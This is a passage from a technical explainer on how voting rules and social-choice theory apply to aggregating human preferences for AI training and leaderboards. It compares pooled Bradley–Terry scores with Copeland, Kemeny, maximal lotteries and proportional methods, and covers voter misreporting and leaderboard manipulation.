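|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2 | −0.2 | −1 | **0.2** |
| B | −1 | 2 | **0.2** | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B comes first with the original scores, but halving the second group's scores puts A first. The right result depends on whether that group cares more or just votes more consistently (a higher inverse temperature, β), and the analyst can't tell which from the votes.

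A group can also have small scores because its members disagree with each other. Suppose 90% of a group values A 4 points above B and 10% values it 4 points below. The average gap is 3.2, but A wins 89% of the group's votes, so a Bradley–Terry model for the group estimates a gap of 2.0. Splitting this group in two would give its members more influence on the overall average.

One remedy is to stretch every group's scores to the same range, but this has the same drawback as stretching individual ratings. Another is to average predicted win rates, as Salganik and Levy do. This limits each group's influence, but the results again depend on which items are on the list, as Borda scores do.

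A single pooled fit is also sensitive to the scale β. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equal groups have utilities of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4) for A, B and C. The pooled model ranks A above B when β is 1 for both groups, but B above A when β is 0.5 for both. B has the higher average utility either way, at 5 compared with 4.5 for A.

### Choosing for everyone

Even if an analyst knew every group's utilities exactly, someone would still have to decide what the AI should do. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use their sets of models: show people several answers, give each user the model that fits them best, or pick a model at random with probability proportional to its weight. The first two don't select a single policy when everyone must live with the same one. The third does, but only by adopting a lottery as the decision rule.

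Community Notes, the system that adds explanatory notes to posts on X, combines a model of ratings with a rule for selecting notes. As *Aggregation* explains, the model estimates how much the rater's general leniency, the ideological match between rater and note, and the note's broader appeal each contribute to a rating. The rule selects notes whose broader appeal exceeds a threshold. The ratings help to estimate the three components, but the designers chose the threshold and decided that ideological agreement shouldn't count. With the same estimates, they could have selected the notes that the larger camp preferred.

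## How do voting rules compare with a pooled logit on the same votes?

Several voting rules need only the pairwise win rates that a developer would use to fit a pooled Bradley–Terry model, but they can choose a different item from the one the model scores highest. The rules below always pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, while pooled scores may not rank it first.

### Rules that use only pairwise results

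Copeland's rule counts how many rivals each item beats by majority and ranks the items by that number. Beating a rival with 51% of the votes counts as much as beating it with 99%.

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. To find it, an analyst takes each possible order of the items and adds up the share of votes against it on every pair. Three items have only six possible orders, but ten have about 3.6 million, and nobody knows a fast method that works for every long list. If every pair gets the same number of votes, the sign estimator by Aouad and colleagues searches for the same ranking.

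A maximal lottery gives each item a chance of being picked. If π_J is the chance of picking item J, and p_JK is J's win rate against K, the chances must satisfy

$$\sum_{J} \pi_J\,(p_{JK} - p_{KJ}) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every item } K$$

so no item beats the lottery on average. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, describe this as a game. Two players each name an item, and the player whose item wins the vote receives the margin of victory. A maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average, and a computer can find one quickly by linear programming.

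In the earlier example about home remedies, 60% of people rank the options A (no warning), B (short warning), C (long warning), and 40% rank them B, C, A. The order A, B, C contradicts 40% of the votes on A against B, 40% on A against C, and none on B against C, for a total of 0.8. The pooled logit's order, B, A, C, has a total of 1.0, so A, B, C ranks higher under Kemeny's rule.

Now take another public, in which 40% rank three items A, B, C, 25% rank them B, C, A, and 35% rank them C, A, B. A beats B with 75% of the votes, B beats C with 65%, and C beats A with 60%, which makes a majority cycle. The rules give these results:

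| Rule | Home remedies | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores | B, A, C | A, C, B |
| Copeland | A, B, C | Three-way tie |
| Kemeny | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Maximal lottery | Always A | A 30%, B 20%, C 50% |

In a three-item cycle, each item's chance in the lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 50 points for A over B, 30 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so C gets 50%, A gets 30% and B gets 20%. The lottery ties with A on average, because B is drawn 20% of the time and loses to A by 50 points, while C is drawn 50% of the time and beats A by 20 points.

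The lottery can always pick the same response even when some responses form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all of them, so the lottery always picks the fourth. The paper proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, the lottery always picks the same response only if that response is the Condorcet winner.

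### Nash learning

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to AI training. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers the first. A preference model can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each response a single score. It also depends less than pooled scores do on which responses developers chose to compare.

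In each round of training, the AI and an opponent each write a response. The AI's reward is the preference model's estimate of the chance that its response beats the opponent's. The opponent is a blend of the AI's current and original behaviour in one variant, and a running average of the AI's past versions in another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that if people with no preference choose at random, and training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the AI's original behaviour, the ideal result is a maximal lottery.

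*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the AI unchanged and instead samples several responses to a prompt, then computes a lottery among them. With linear programming, the computing time grows roughly as the number of responses to the power 3.5, so ten times as many responses would take about 3,000 times as long. The paper proposes a faster method that starts with a mix of responses and repeatedly adjusts it to do better against itself.

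### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more items into a collective ranking while meeting three conditions. If everybody prefers A to B, the collective ranking must place A above B. The collective order of A and B must depend only on how each person ranks those two items. And no one person's preferences may always decide the result.

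Arrow's condition on A and B and the property of choice models are both called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but Arrow's condition concerns the collective ranking rather than the odds in people's choices. Pooled scores, Copeland and Kemeny all fail Arrow's condition. In the cycle above, Kemeny ranks A above C, but if the developer removed B, C would beat A with 60% of the votes.

Arrow's theorem leaves several possibilities open, although *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) argues that it limits any attempt to train AI democratically. The theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real disagreements are often simpler. If the options lie along a line, such as warnings of different lengths, and people like an option less the further it is from their favourite, majorities can't form a cycle. Majority voting among an odd number of people then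 meets Arrow's other conditions.

The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings. If an analyst somehow had utilities that could be compared between people, ranking items by average utility would satisfy conditions corresponding to the theorem's.

Another option is to choose by lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that maximal lotteries are the only random rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions, though the version of independence is weaker than Arrow's. Removing an item that the lottery never picks leaves the lottery unchanged, but removing one that it sometimes picks can change the other items' chances. If the developer removed C from the cycle, A's chance would rise from 30% to 100%.

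*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also uses the economist Amartya Sen's theorem that respecting unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide personal matters. Suppose an assistant could tell crude jokes to Ann, to Ben or to neither. Ann would prefer neither, but would rather hear the jokes herself than have Ben hear them. Ben would most like Ann to hear them, then himself, then neither. If Ann decides about her own chats, "neither" beats "Ann", and if Ben decides about his, "Ben" beats "neither". But both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", which completes a cycle. The conflict arises only because each cares what the other hears. A developer could reasonably ignore those preferences about other people's chats and let people choose their own settings.

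### Does standard training break basic voting axioms?

Arrow's conditions are examples of axioms, properties that a good voting rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that developers should judge methods of combining preferences by such axioms, because people who disagree about AI behaviour may simply have different values.

They focus on two axioms. Pareto optimality requires a method to rank A above B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists. A Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality when it can set each item's score freely and every pair gets the same number of votes. Even then, it can fail pairwise majority consistency, as it does in the home-remedies example.

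As noted earlier, a reward model that scores responses by their features can fail even Pareto optimality. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of detail and warmth. Response A has 2 points for detail and 1 for warmth, B has 1 for each, and C has none. Seventy per cent of people like both qualities equally, so they rank A, B, C. The other 30% dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank C, B, A.

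Every pair then splits 70 to 30. A and B differ only in detail, while B and C differ in both detail and warmth, yet A beats B by the same margin as B beats C. The best fit therefore gives detail a weight of 0.58 and warmth a weight of zero. If one new response has 1 point less detail than another but 2 points more warmth, everyone prefers it, but the model scores it 0.58 lower.

Ge and colleagues prove that a fitted model can rank a response below one that everyone considers worse, even if people have ranked both responses and every pair gets the same number of votes. In their example, the two responses are nearly identical, so getting their order right improves the fit very little, and votes on other pairs determine the weights. The result covers a broad class of fitting methods besides Bradley–Terry.

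A more flexible reward model can still have this problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that both axioms can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks. But the polynomial counterexample needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A flexible enough model could fit any fixed set of responses without this error.

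The choice of comparisons also matters. Hollender and Kraiczy show that a reward model with weighted features can satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover every direction of difference equally, all the differences are the same size, and some further assumptions hold. Even then, the model can violate pairwise majority consistency. In the example above, some comparisons that varied only warmth would have shown that most people value it.

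Ge and colleagues propose a method based on Copeland's rule. It considers only the responses that some set of weights can put first without contradicting a unanimous preference, and gives first place to the one with the highest Copeland score. It then fills each later place in the same way. The method satisfies both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality. Replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice secures pairwise majority consistency in a model with weighted features, but no such model can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority.

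Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system with a reward model, works well in practice if it breaks these axioms. They point out that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one judgement, each win rate is 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many others it beats. The Bradley–Terry fit then gives the same order as Copeland's rule and satisfies pairwise majority consistency.

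However, the "majority" on each pair is then a single person, who may not agree with most of the public. Suppose a different random person judges each pair in the home-remedies example. A, the public's Condorcet winner, comes first only if it wins both of its votes, which happens 36% of the time, while B comes first 40% of the time. The remaining 24% are three-way ties.

A reward model also learns from many prompts. If it saw thousands of similar questions about home remedies, it would probably learn that answers without a warning beat answers with a short one about 60% of the time. Its scores would then follow the Borda score again, even though only one person judged each pair.

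When several people judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend fitting the model to the majority's choice instead of the individual votes. They prove that this ranks items by Copeland's rule and, if each score can vary freely, satisfies both axioms. In the home-remedies example, A would come first about 72% of the time with 25 votes per pair and 96% with 101. With standard fitting, more votes would make B more likely to come first.

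Majority labels discard the size of each majority, so this method can't show whether the public split 51 to 49 or agreed completely. It also doesn't settle whether following the majority is the right aim, and Ambuehl and Bernheim's participants mostly favoured compromises over majority winners.

### Can people gain by misreporting?

Under Borda-like rules, people can help their favourite by voting insincerely on other pairs. With honest votes, B has the highest Borda score in the home-remedies example, at 0.7 against 0.6 for A. But suppose some of A's supporters vote for the long warning over the short one, although they like the long one least. Each percentage point of the public that does this lowers B's score by 0.005. If just over 20% of the public does this, or about a third of A's supporters, A moves into first place.

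In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested this tactic on a public set of over 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. They chose a model to promote and added up to 10,000 votes on randomly chosen pairs. Each added vote went to the chosen model if it was in the pair, and otherwise to the weaker of the two models. This raised models by up to 15 places, and 21 of the 55 rose by more than ten. A slower method, which recalculated the rankings before each vote, raised some by 20 places.

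Ten thousand manipulated votes is a lot, but raising a model two or three places often took fewer than 2,000. Voters trying to manipulate the ranking also have to work out which models wrote the responses. The researchers identified models with downloadable weights with over 80% precision by measuring how likely each candidate model was to write a given response. For other models, they used a simpler method that compared the text with a sample from each candidate, which was less accurate but did better than chance.

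Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries resist one form of this attack, because votes on pairs that don't include a Condorcet winner can't remove it from first place. When there is a cycle, though, voters can still gain by voting insincerely. In the cycle above, 25% of people rank the items B, C, A. If they vote for C over B, C beats B with 60% of the votes and becomes the Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule then picks C instead of A, their last choice. Under a maximal lottery, C becomes certain to win, which removes a 30% chance of A and a 20% chance of B. Many of these voters would prefer that.

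The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if a rule always picks one winner without using chance, and at least three items can win, then either one person decides the result or somebody can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Some random rules avoid this problem. If a rule picks a voter at random and adopts their favourite, nobody can gain by naming a different item.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this line of argument to measure how much average utility a training method can lose by never rewarding misreporting. They prove that in the worst case such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, where k is the number of people judging responses. With 100 people, that is 1%. The bound comes from extreme cases, such as one person whose tastes oppose everyone else's but whose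 choice always wins.

They also show that two existing methods for training models on the preferences of people with different tastes reward misreporting. In one of them, a single person can do great damage by pretending to care about a feature that nobody values. In pairwise votes, people exaggerate by voting more consistently than their actual preferences warrant, because a model infers a strong preference from consistent votes.

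Kleine Buening and colleagues reduce this incentive by fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person and taking the median of each feature's weight. Suppose three people give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 3. If the third person pretends theirs is 30, the average rises from 2 to 11, but the median stays at 2. The method then chooses the AI behaviour that does best under cautious estimates of these medians. Any remaining gain from misreporting shrinks as each person judges more pairs, provided the pairs are varied enough.

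This guarantee assumes that the AI can adjust each feature independently. This assumption would fail if, say, adding detail always made a response longer. The method also needs enough votes from each person to estimate all their weights, and most existing datasets have too few.

### Near-duplicates, votes and random answers

Adding copies of a losing item can change the pooled ranking, as the section on fitted scores showed. Fleisig and colleagues tested this in their Arena data by adding ten copies of whichever model would most help a chosen model. Most of the chosen models rose one to seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th.

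When there is a Condorcet winner, copies of other items don't affect which item comes first under Copeland, Kemeny or a maximal lottery. In a cycle, they can. Suppose the developer adds two copies of C to the cycle above, and people split evenly between any two versions of C:

| Rule | First choice with one C | First choice with three versions of C |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores | A | B |
| Copeland | Three-way tie | B |
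| Kemeny | A | B |
| Maximal lottery | A 30%, B 20%, C 50% | A 30%, B 20%, the versions of C share 50% |

B gains under the first three rules because it beats every version of C. A maximal lottery divides C's share among its versions and leaves the other shares unchanged. That makes it useful for AI responses, where near-copies are common. A near-copy that is slightly better or worse than the original could still shift the lottery a little.

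Majority rules can need many more votes than a Borda score, because they depend on which side wins each pair. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a pair, it takes about 65 votes to have a 95% chance of finding the right winner. If it splits 51 to 49, it takes about 6,800. With 100 items, collecting 65 votes on each of the 4,950 pairs would take about 320,000 votes. If each item instead met random opponents, about 19,000 votes in total would measure each item's Borda score, or average win rate, to within about 5 percentage points.

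These figures aren't strictly comparable, because knowing every average to within 5 points doesn't determine the order of close items. An organiser who wants only a Condorcet winner can save votes by dropping the loser of each comparison, then testing the remaining item against any it hasn't been compared with. This takes fewer than 200 pairs for 100 items. Ge and colleagues note that their Copeland-based method doesn't need anyone's complete ranking, only the direction of each majority and any unanimous preferences, which a developer can estimate from a sample. A preference model can predict the results for pairs that nobody has judged, but those predictions may be wrong.

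Randomizing the answer can make the result less sensitive to small changes in the makeup of the public. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people. The first prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B, and each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the public, pooled scores put A first, so training without a penalty would always produce A. If the first type grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33% each, B comes first instead. A maximal lottery barely changes, giving A, B and C probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first case and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second.

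But a lottery can still change suddenly when support shifts slightly. With only two items, it picks A every time if 51% prefer A, but never if 49% do. It also doesn't share answers in proportion to support. In the home-remedies example, the 40% who want a warning never get one.

Random answers do little harm when someone asks for a birthday poem, and most chatbots already vary their wording. But it would be hard to justify or test a chatbot that gave a safety warning to some users and not to others who asked the same question. Users could also ask again until they got the answer they wanted. A company choosing a single default could draw from the lottery once and keep the result, but people who preferred another option might reasonably object to losing by chance. The company could instead treat a mixed lottery as a sign that no option beats every rival by majority vote.

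### How often do the rules disagree?

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, with a standard reward model and with a method that approximates a maximal lottery. Both used the same 2,048 artificial votes about which of three colours is best. The researchers tried three publics:

| Artificial public | Standard training | Lottery-based training |
|---|---|---|
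| 60% rank blue, red, green; 40% rank red, green, blue | Red | Blue |
| The same people without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three equal groups in a majority cycle | Green | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first public has the same pattern as the home-remedies example, and standard training picked the item with the highest Borda score instead of the majority's favourite. In the cycle, all three colours had equal support, so standard training picked green only by chance. The two methods gave different results in two of the three cases, but the researchers designed these cases to separate them. The results confirm the theory in a trained model, but they don't show how often the methods would differ on real preferences.

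Munos and colleagues compared Nash learning with standard training on a more realistic task, summarising online posts, and had a language model judge which summaries were better. This tests summary quality, but not whether the methods would choose differently for a divided public.

As a rough benchmark, if everyone in a large public ranked three items at random, there would be a Condorcet winner about 91% of the time, and that winner would also have the highest Borda score in about 90% of those cases. Real preferences aren't random, and the rules should agree more often when people share many tastes. Arena's votes show little sign of cycles, so pooled scores and majority rules probably rank its models similarly, except those that are closely matched.

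Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with only three people judging, a cycle somewhere in the list becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues attribute the increase in cycles to the number of people instead, but with three items and random rankings, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% however many people vote. A result of this kind must also assume substantial disagreement, since people who all rank the responses the same way never produce a cycle. A cycle among poor responses doesn't change the winner if a better response beats them all.

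## How can a summary represent minorities?

Two publics can produce identical pairwise results even though the pooled ranking serves one well and the other badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six AI models, A to F. In the first public, 60% of people rank the models A, B, C, D, E, F, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second public has ten groups of equal size, with the rankings ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA and ACDFEB.

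In both publics, each model wins 60% of votes against every model later in the alphabet, so a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks them from A to F. Suppose people try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In the second public, everyone's favourite is among these three. In the first, 40% of people like these three least, and their favourite, F, is ranked last.

A method that uses only pairwise win rates has to give both publics the same ranking. It could rank A first, F second and B third. That would help the 40% in the first public, but 20% of the second public would lose their favourite, C, from the top three. To do better, an analyst needs several votes from the same person.

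### A place near the top of the list

Haghtalab and colleagues judge a leaderboard by local stability, a condition from research on electing committees. Take the top k models as a set W. The set is locally stable if, for every model X outside it,

$$\text{share of people who prefer X to every model in } W \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}$$

A ranking is locally stable if, at every cutoff k, at most 1/k of people prefer the same lower-ranked option to all of the top k. In the first public, 40% of people prefer F to the top three, A, B and C, which is above the limit of a third. The same 40% also prefer F to all of the top five, where the limit is only 20%. Moving F to second place would bring every cutoff within its limit, and the majority would still have A at the top.

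To choose k models, the researchers' procedure works in rounds. The first round fills about half of the places, the second about a quarter, and so on. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a lottery over sets of models of the right size, such that no outside model is too popular compared with a randomly drawn set.
2. From the sets the lottery could draw, pick the one that leaves the fewest people unsatisfied. A person is satisfied if they like the best model in the set at least as much as the best model in about a quarter or more of the lottery's draws.
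3. Leave out the satisfied people and repeat the process for everyone else.

The number of unsatisfied people falls to about a quarter in each round, while the number of places only halves, so the people who are hardest to please get more places per head. If we ignore sampling error, round t involves at most (1/4)^(t−1) of the public and fills k/2^t places. Among those people, at most 4 × 2^t/k are satisfied in that round and still prefer a given outside model to the whole set. Adding up the rounds gives

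$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{t-1} \frac{4 \cdot 2^t}{k} = \frac{8}{k} + \frac{4}{k} + \frac{2}{k} + \dots = \frac{16}{k}$$

The procedure guarantees that, for any model left out, at most about 16/k of the public prefer it to all k chosen models. This guarantee is weak for short lists, since 16/k is at least 100% until k exceeds 16. To build a complete ranking, the researchers combine sets that double in size, which raises the limit to about 64/k.

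The number of votes each person must cast grows roughly in proportion to k. A leaderboard with a stable top ten would therefore need far more votes from each visitor than Arena's data from January 2024 contains, where the average is fewer than three. The procedure also uses a person's earlier votes to decide which pair to show next, so nobody can run it on votes Arena has already collected. And it assumes that each person has one fixed ranking and always votes by it, whatever the prompt.

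Haghtalab and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated public built from Arena's data. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking to each category. Each simulated person's ranking was a random variation on one of these. When people stayed close to their category's ranking, the pooled ranking violated local stability for the top four and the top five. With more variation, it violated local stability only for the top five, and with a great deal of variation it never did, because no large groups remained. Two new methods satisfied local stability at every cutoff. The one that adds models one at a time did slightly better than the other, although only the other has a strong guarantee.

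The simulated groups differ by the kind of prompt they care about, so the result is more about differences in tasks than in values. Local stability also guarantees little to a large minority. If 40% of people share the same tastes, one good model in the top ten is enough to satisfy them, whereas a proportional rule would give them about four. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that one well-known proportional condition can't be checked for a list of k models, even if people rank every possible set of k.

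### What averaging gives a minority

A leaderboard can include options that suit different people because they choose from it, but a single policy has to settle each dispute one way. In 2018, researchers proposed a method for doing this using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The method would estimate how much weight each participant gave to features of the outcome, such as the ages of the people involved, and then average those weights.

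Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, ask how often a minority would get its way under this method. They imagine two groups whose members all agree with one another. Each group's weights form an arrow of length 1, and the angle between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the minority's share of the disputes is

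$$\frac{\text{angle between the majority's arrow and the average}}{\text{angle between the majority's arrow and the minority's}}$$

For a minority of 30%, this works out as follows:

| Angle between the groups | Share of cases the groups dispute | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. As the arrows turn away from each other, the majority's weights cancel more of the minority's, and the average increasingly favours the majority. If the two groups wanted exactly opposite things, the minority would never win.

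Misreporting makes the minority's position worse. Suppose the 70% majority cares only about brevity and the minority only about warmth, so the angle between their preferences is 90°. If everyone is honest, the average gives brevity a weight of 0.7 and warmth a weight of 0.3. But the majority can claim to dislike warmth by reporting 0.90 for brevity and −0.43 for warmth. The average weight on warmth is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or zero, so the majority wins every dispute.

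Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel out the minority's report in this way. So in any equilibrium, where neither group gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are similar in size and nearly opposed, no such equilibrium exists, and each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other. The researchers also argue, less formally, that members don't need to coordinate for this to happen.

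The medians that Kleine Buening and colleagues use wouldn't help the minority here. With two uniform groups, the median of each weight is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest.

### Sharing answers in proportion

The rule mentioned earlier as a defence against misreporting, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences, also lets a 30% minority decide 30% of the disputes. But economists have tended to find it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone who wasn't picked.

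It also requires the analyst to know people's favourites, which pairwise results don't show. In the example at the start of this section, F is the favourite of 40% of the first public and of nobody in the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, therefore approximate the random choice, in a method they call population-proportional alignment. Everyone whose favourite is A votes for A in every pair, so the share of people who like A best can't exceed A's lowest win rate against any rival. If we call this lowest win rate ℓ_A, the method picks A with probability

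$$\pi_A = \frac{\ell_A}{\sum_J \ell_J}$$

In the home-remedies example, the lowest win rates are 60% for no warning, 40% for the short warning and zero for the long one. The method gives no warning 60% of the time and a short warning 40% of the time, which matches the sizes of the two groups exactly. A maximal lottery would never give a warning.

With six models and the two publics above, the approximation is much rougher. A's lowest win rate is 60% and every other model's is 40%, so the method picks A 23% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. In the first public, the method would pick a model that is nobody's favourite about 62% of the time.

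Kim and colleagues prove that their method gives an item at least its supporters' share of the public divided by the sum of every item's lowest win rate. F's supporters are 40% of the first public, and the lowest win rates add up to 2.6, which gives the 15%. The developer can calculate this sum from the votes to see how close to proportional the result must be. Kim and colleagues also prove that, with M items, no method based on pairwise results can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in all publics.

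They also limit the gains from misreporting. A group with a share w of the public can't raise its favourite's chance above (1 + w)/2, so a group of 40% can't raise it above 70%. Adding near-copies of an option is more effective. If the developer adds a second, almost identical short warning to the home-remedies example, each version has a lowest win rate of 40%. The chance of a short warning then rises from 40% to 57%, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

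Proportional sharing can't be combined with a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner, because such a rule gives every other item a chance of zero. Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves gradually from one to the other. They tested it with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they simulated 100,000 votes:

| Method | Win rate against a random film | Share of its proportional chance that the worst-treated film gets |
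|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores | 78% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0% |
| Proportional method | 60% | 49% |
| Proportional method, set to favour the strongest film | 78% | 0% |

The proportional method gives up most of the advantage over a random film. The trade-off was similar in a test with a small language model and invented colour preferences, but weaker on more realistic prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. For answers in different styles, the proportional method had a win rate of 84%, compared with 85% for standard training, and the worst-treated group got 50% of its proportional chance, compared with 38% under standard training. Kim and colleagues suspect that errors in sorting the responses into groups hid some of the effect.

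A developer with many decisions to make could divide them among people with different preferences instead of settling each one at random. A voting rule can, for example, give people who lost the last few decisions more influence over the next. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests proportional rules of this general kind on the Moral Machine data, using 100 successive decisions with 100 options each. This approach suits a long series of similar decisions better than a single important one.

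### Ranking only where enough people agree

Another approach is to rank one item above another only when few people would object. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun, 2025) sorts items into tiers and doesn't compare items within a tier. An item can be in a higher tier than another only if no more than a chosen share of people prefer the lower one. If that share is set to zero, the ranking includes only comparisons that nobody opposes. If it is set just under 50%, the ranking makes as many comparisons as it can without overruling a majority.

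The algorithm draws an arrow from item A to item B if the number of people who prefer A or are indifferent exceeds the limit for ranking B above A. Items connected by a loop of arrows go into the same tier, and the remaining arrows put the tiers in order. The resulting ranking orders as many pairs of items as the limit allows.

For both publics with six models, any limit below 40% puts all six in one tier, and a limit of 40% gives the full order from A to F. Readers can see from the tiers that people disagree about every pair, but not whether the disagreement comes from two opposing camps or ten overlapping groups, because the method uses the same pairwise results as the pooled model.

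Tiers can also conceal agreement. In the home-remedies example, everyone prefers the short warning to the long one, but a limit below 40% puts all three options in one tier. If the short warning ranked above the long one, the option with no warning would have to rank either above the long warning, against the wishes of 40% of people, or below the short warning, against the wishes of 60%.

Kadekodi and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner is alone in the top tier once the limit is high enough. The lowest limit at which this happens shows how contested the winner is. Adding an item can merge tiers but never reverse the order of two items, so companies can't move one option past another by adding the extra long warning from earlier.

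Results on real preferences vary widely. Five sources on American law schools agreed enough to produce 15 tiers for 20 schools without overruling a majority, although Yale and Stanford tied at the top. When 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, the method could produce a complete order only with a limit of 48%.

The researchers also used the method to prepare training data for a model that detects toxic conversations. Five people labelled 350 conversations, and the team tested the models against labels from 118 other people. The average error rate, with toxic and harmless conversations weighted equally, was 39.9% with selective aggregation and 44.5% with a Borda-style score. Even the better model often disagreed with people, though guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

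The method needs far more votes than most AI datasets contain. It treats a missing vote as possible opposition, so one item can rank above another only if more than half of all participants have said they prefer it. If each person sees a small fraction of the pairs, all the items end up in one tier. Even with complete data, a company that has to choose one default may find several options in the top tier.

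### The worst-off group

Some methods choose the option that gives the worst-off group the highest utility. In the first section's example, the worst-off group's utility is 0 with the brief reply, 1 with the explained reply and 3 with the walk-through. These methods would therefore choose the walk-through, which also has the highest average utility.

The size of the worst-off group doesn't affect the result, though. If the people who can't follow the other replies made up 1% of the public instead of 15%, the walk-through would still win, even though the other 99% would each lose a point compared with the explained reply. The result also depends on where each group's zero lies.

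AI developers can apply the idea to training without measuring utility. Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method from 2024, labels each vote with the voter's group and gives more weight to groups whose votes the model predicts badly. It aims to minimize the largest prediction error of any group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out a weakness in this aim. A group may be hard to predict because its members disagree or vote carelessly. Once a second group's error is lower than the first's, reducing it further does not serve this aim, even if the model could predict the second group much better.

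Another option, which Brodkey and colleagues attribute to a separate 2026 paper, is to maximise average utility while guaranteeing certain groups a minimum. This limits how much the majority can be asked to give up, but someone has to set the minimum.

### Approval across groups

A developer can also look for rules that every group accepts. Polis, an online consultation tool, takes this approach. Participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements, mostly written by other participants, and the software groups people who vote alike. It can then rank statements by multiplying the groups' approval rates instead of averaging approval across all participants.

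Suppose a public has one group with 80% of the people and another with 20%:

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Approval overall | Product of the groups' rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 90% | 45% | **81%** | 0.41 |
| Second rule | 65% | 65% | 65% | **0.42** |

The first rule is more popular overall, but the second ranks higher by the product because a majority of each group supports it. The size of the groups doesn't affect the product.

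In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow. They selected statements with support across the opinion groups, turned them into a "constitution" (a written list of principles), and trained an experimental model on it. Community Notes, described earlier, uses a related idea.

Approval votes show whether people find something acceptable, which pairwise votes can't do. They can also reveal a compromise. If everyone in the first public with six models approved of their top four, C and D would have unanimous support, even though the two groups rank the models in opposite orders. But this result depends on where people set their threshold for approval. If they approved of only their top three, no model would have support from both groups.

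This approach works best for recording views that people share. A constitution made only of widely accepted statements gives little guidance on the questions that divided the groups, and the developer or the model still has to answer them.

### Different answers for different groups

Many conflicts disappear if an assistant can give different people different responses. Suppose half of the public values response A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half does the reverse. Any single response, or any lottery between the two, gives an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half the response it prefers raises the average to 1.

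Brodkey and colleagues ask how to do this when people belong to several groups at once. Training a separate model for each combination of groups would soon become impractical, since ten groups can overlap in up to 1,024 ways. Their method instead keeps a lottery over the responses for each group, along with a weight that sets how much influence the lottery has. It learns from one vote per person:

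1. When a person arrives, mix the lotteries of all the groups they belong to.
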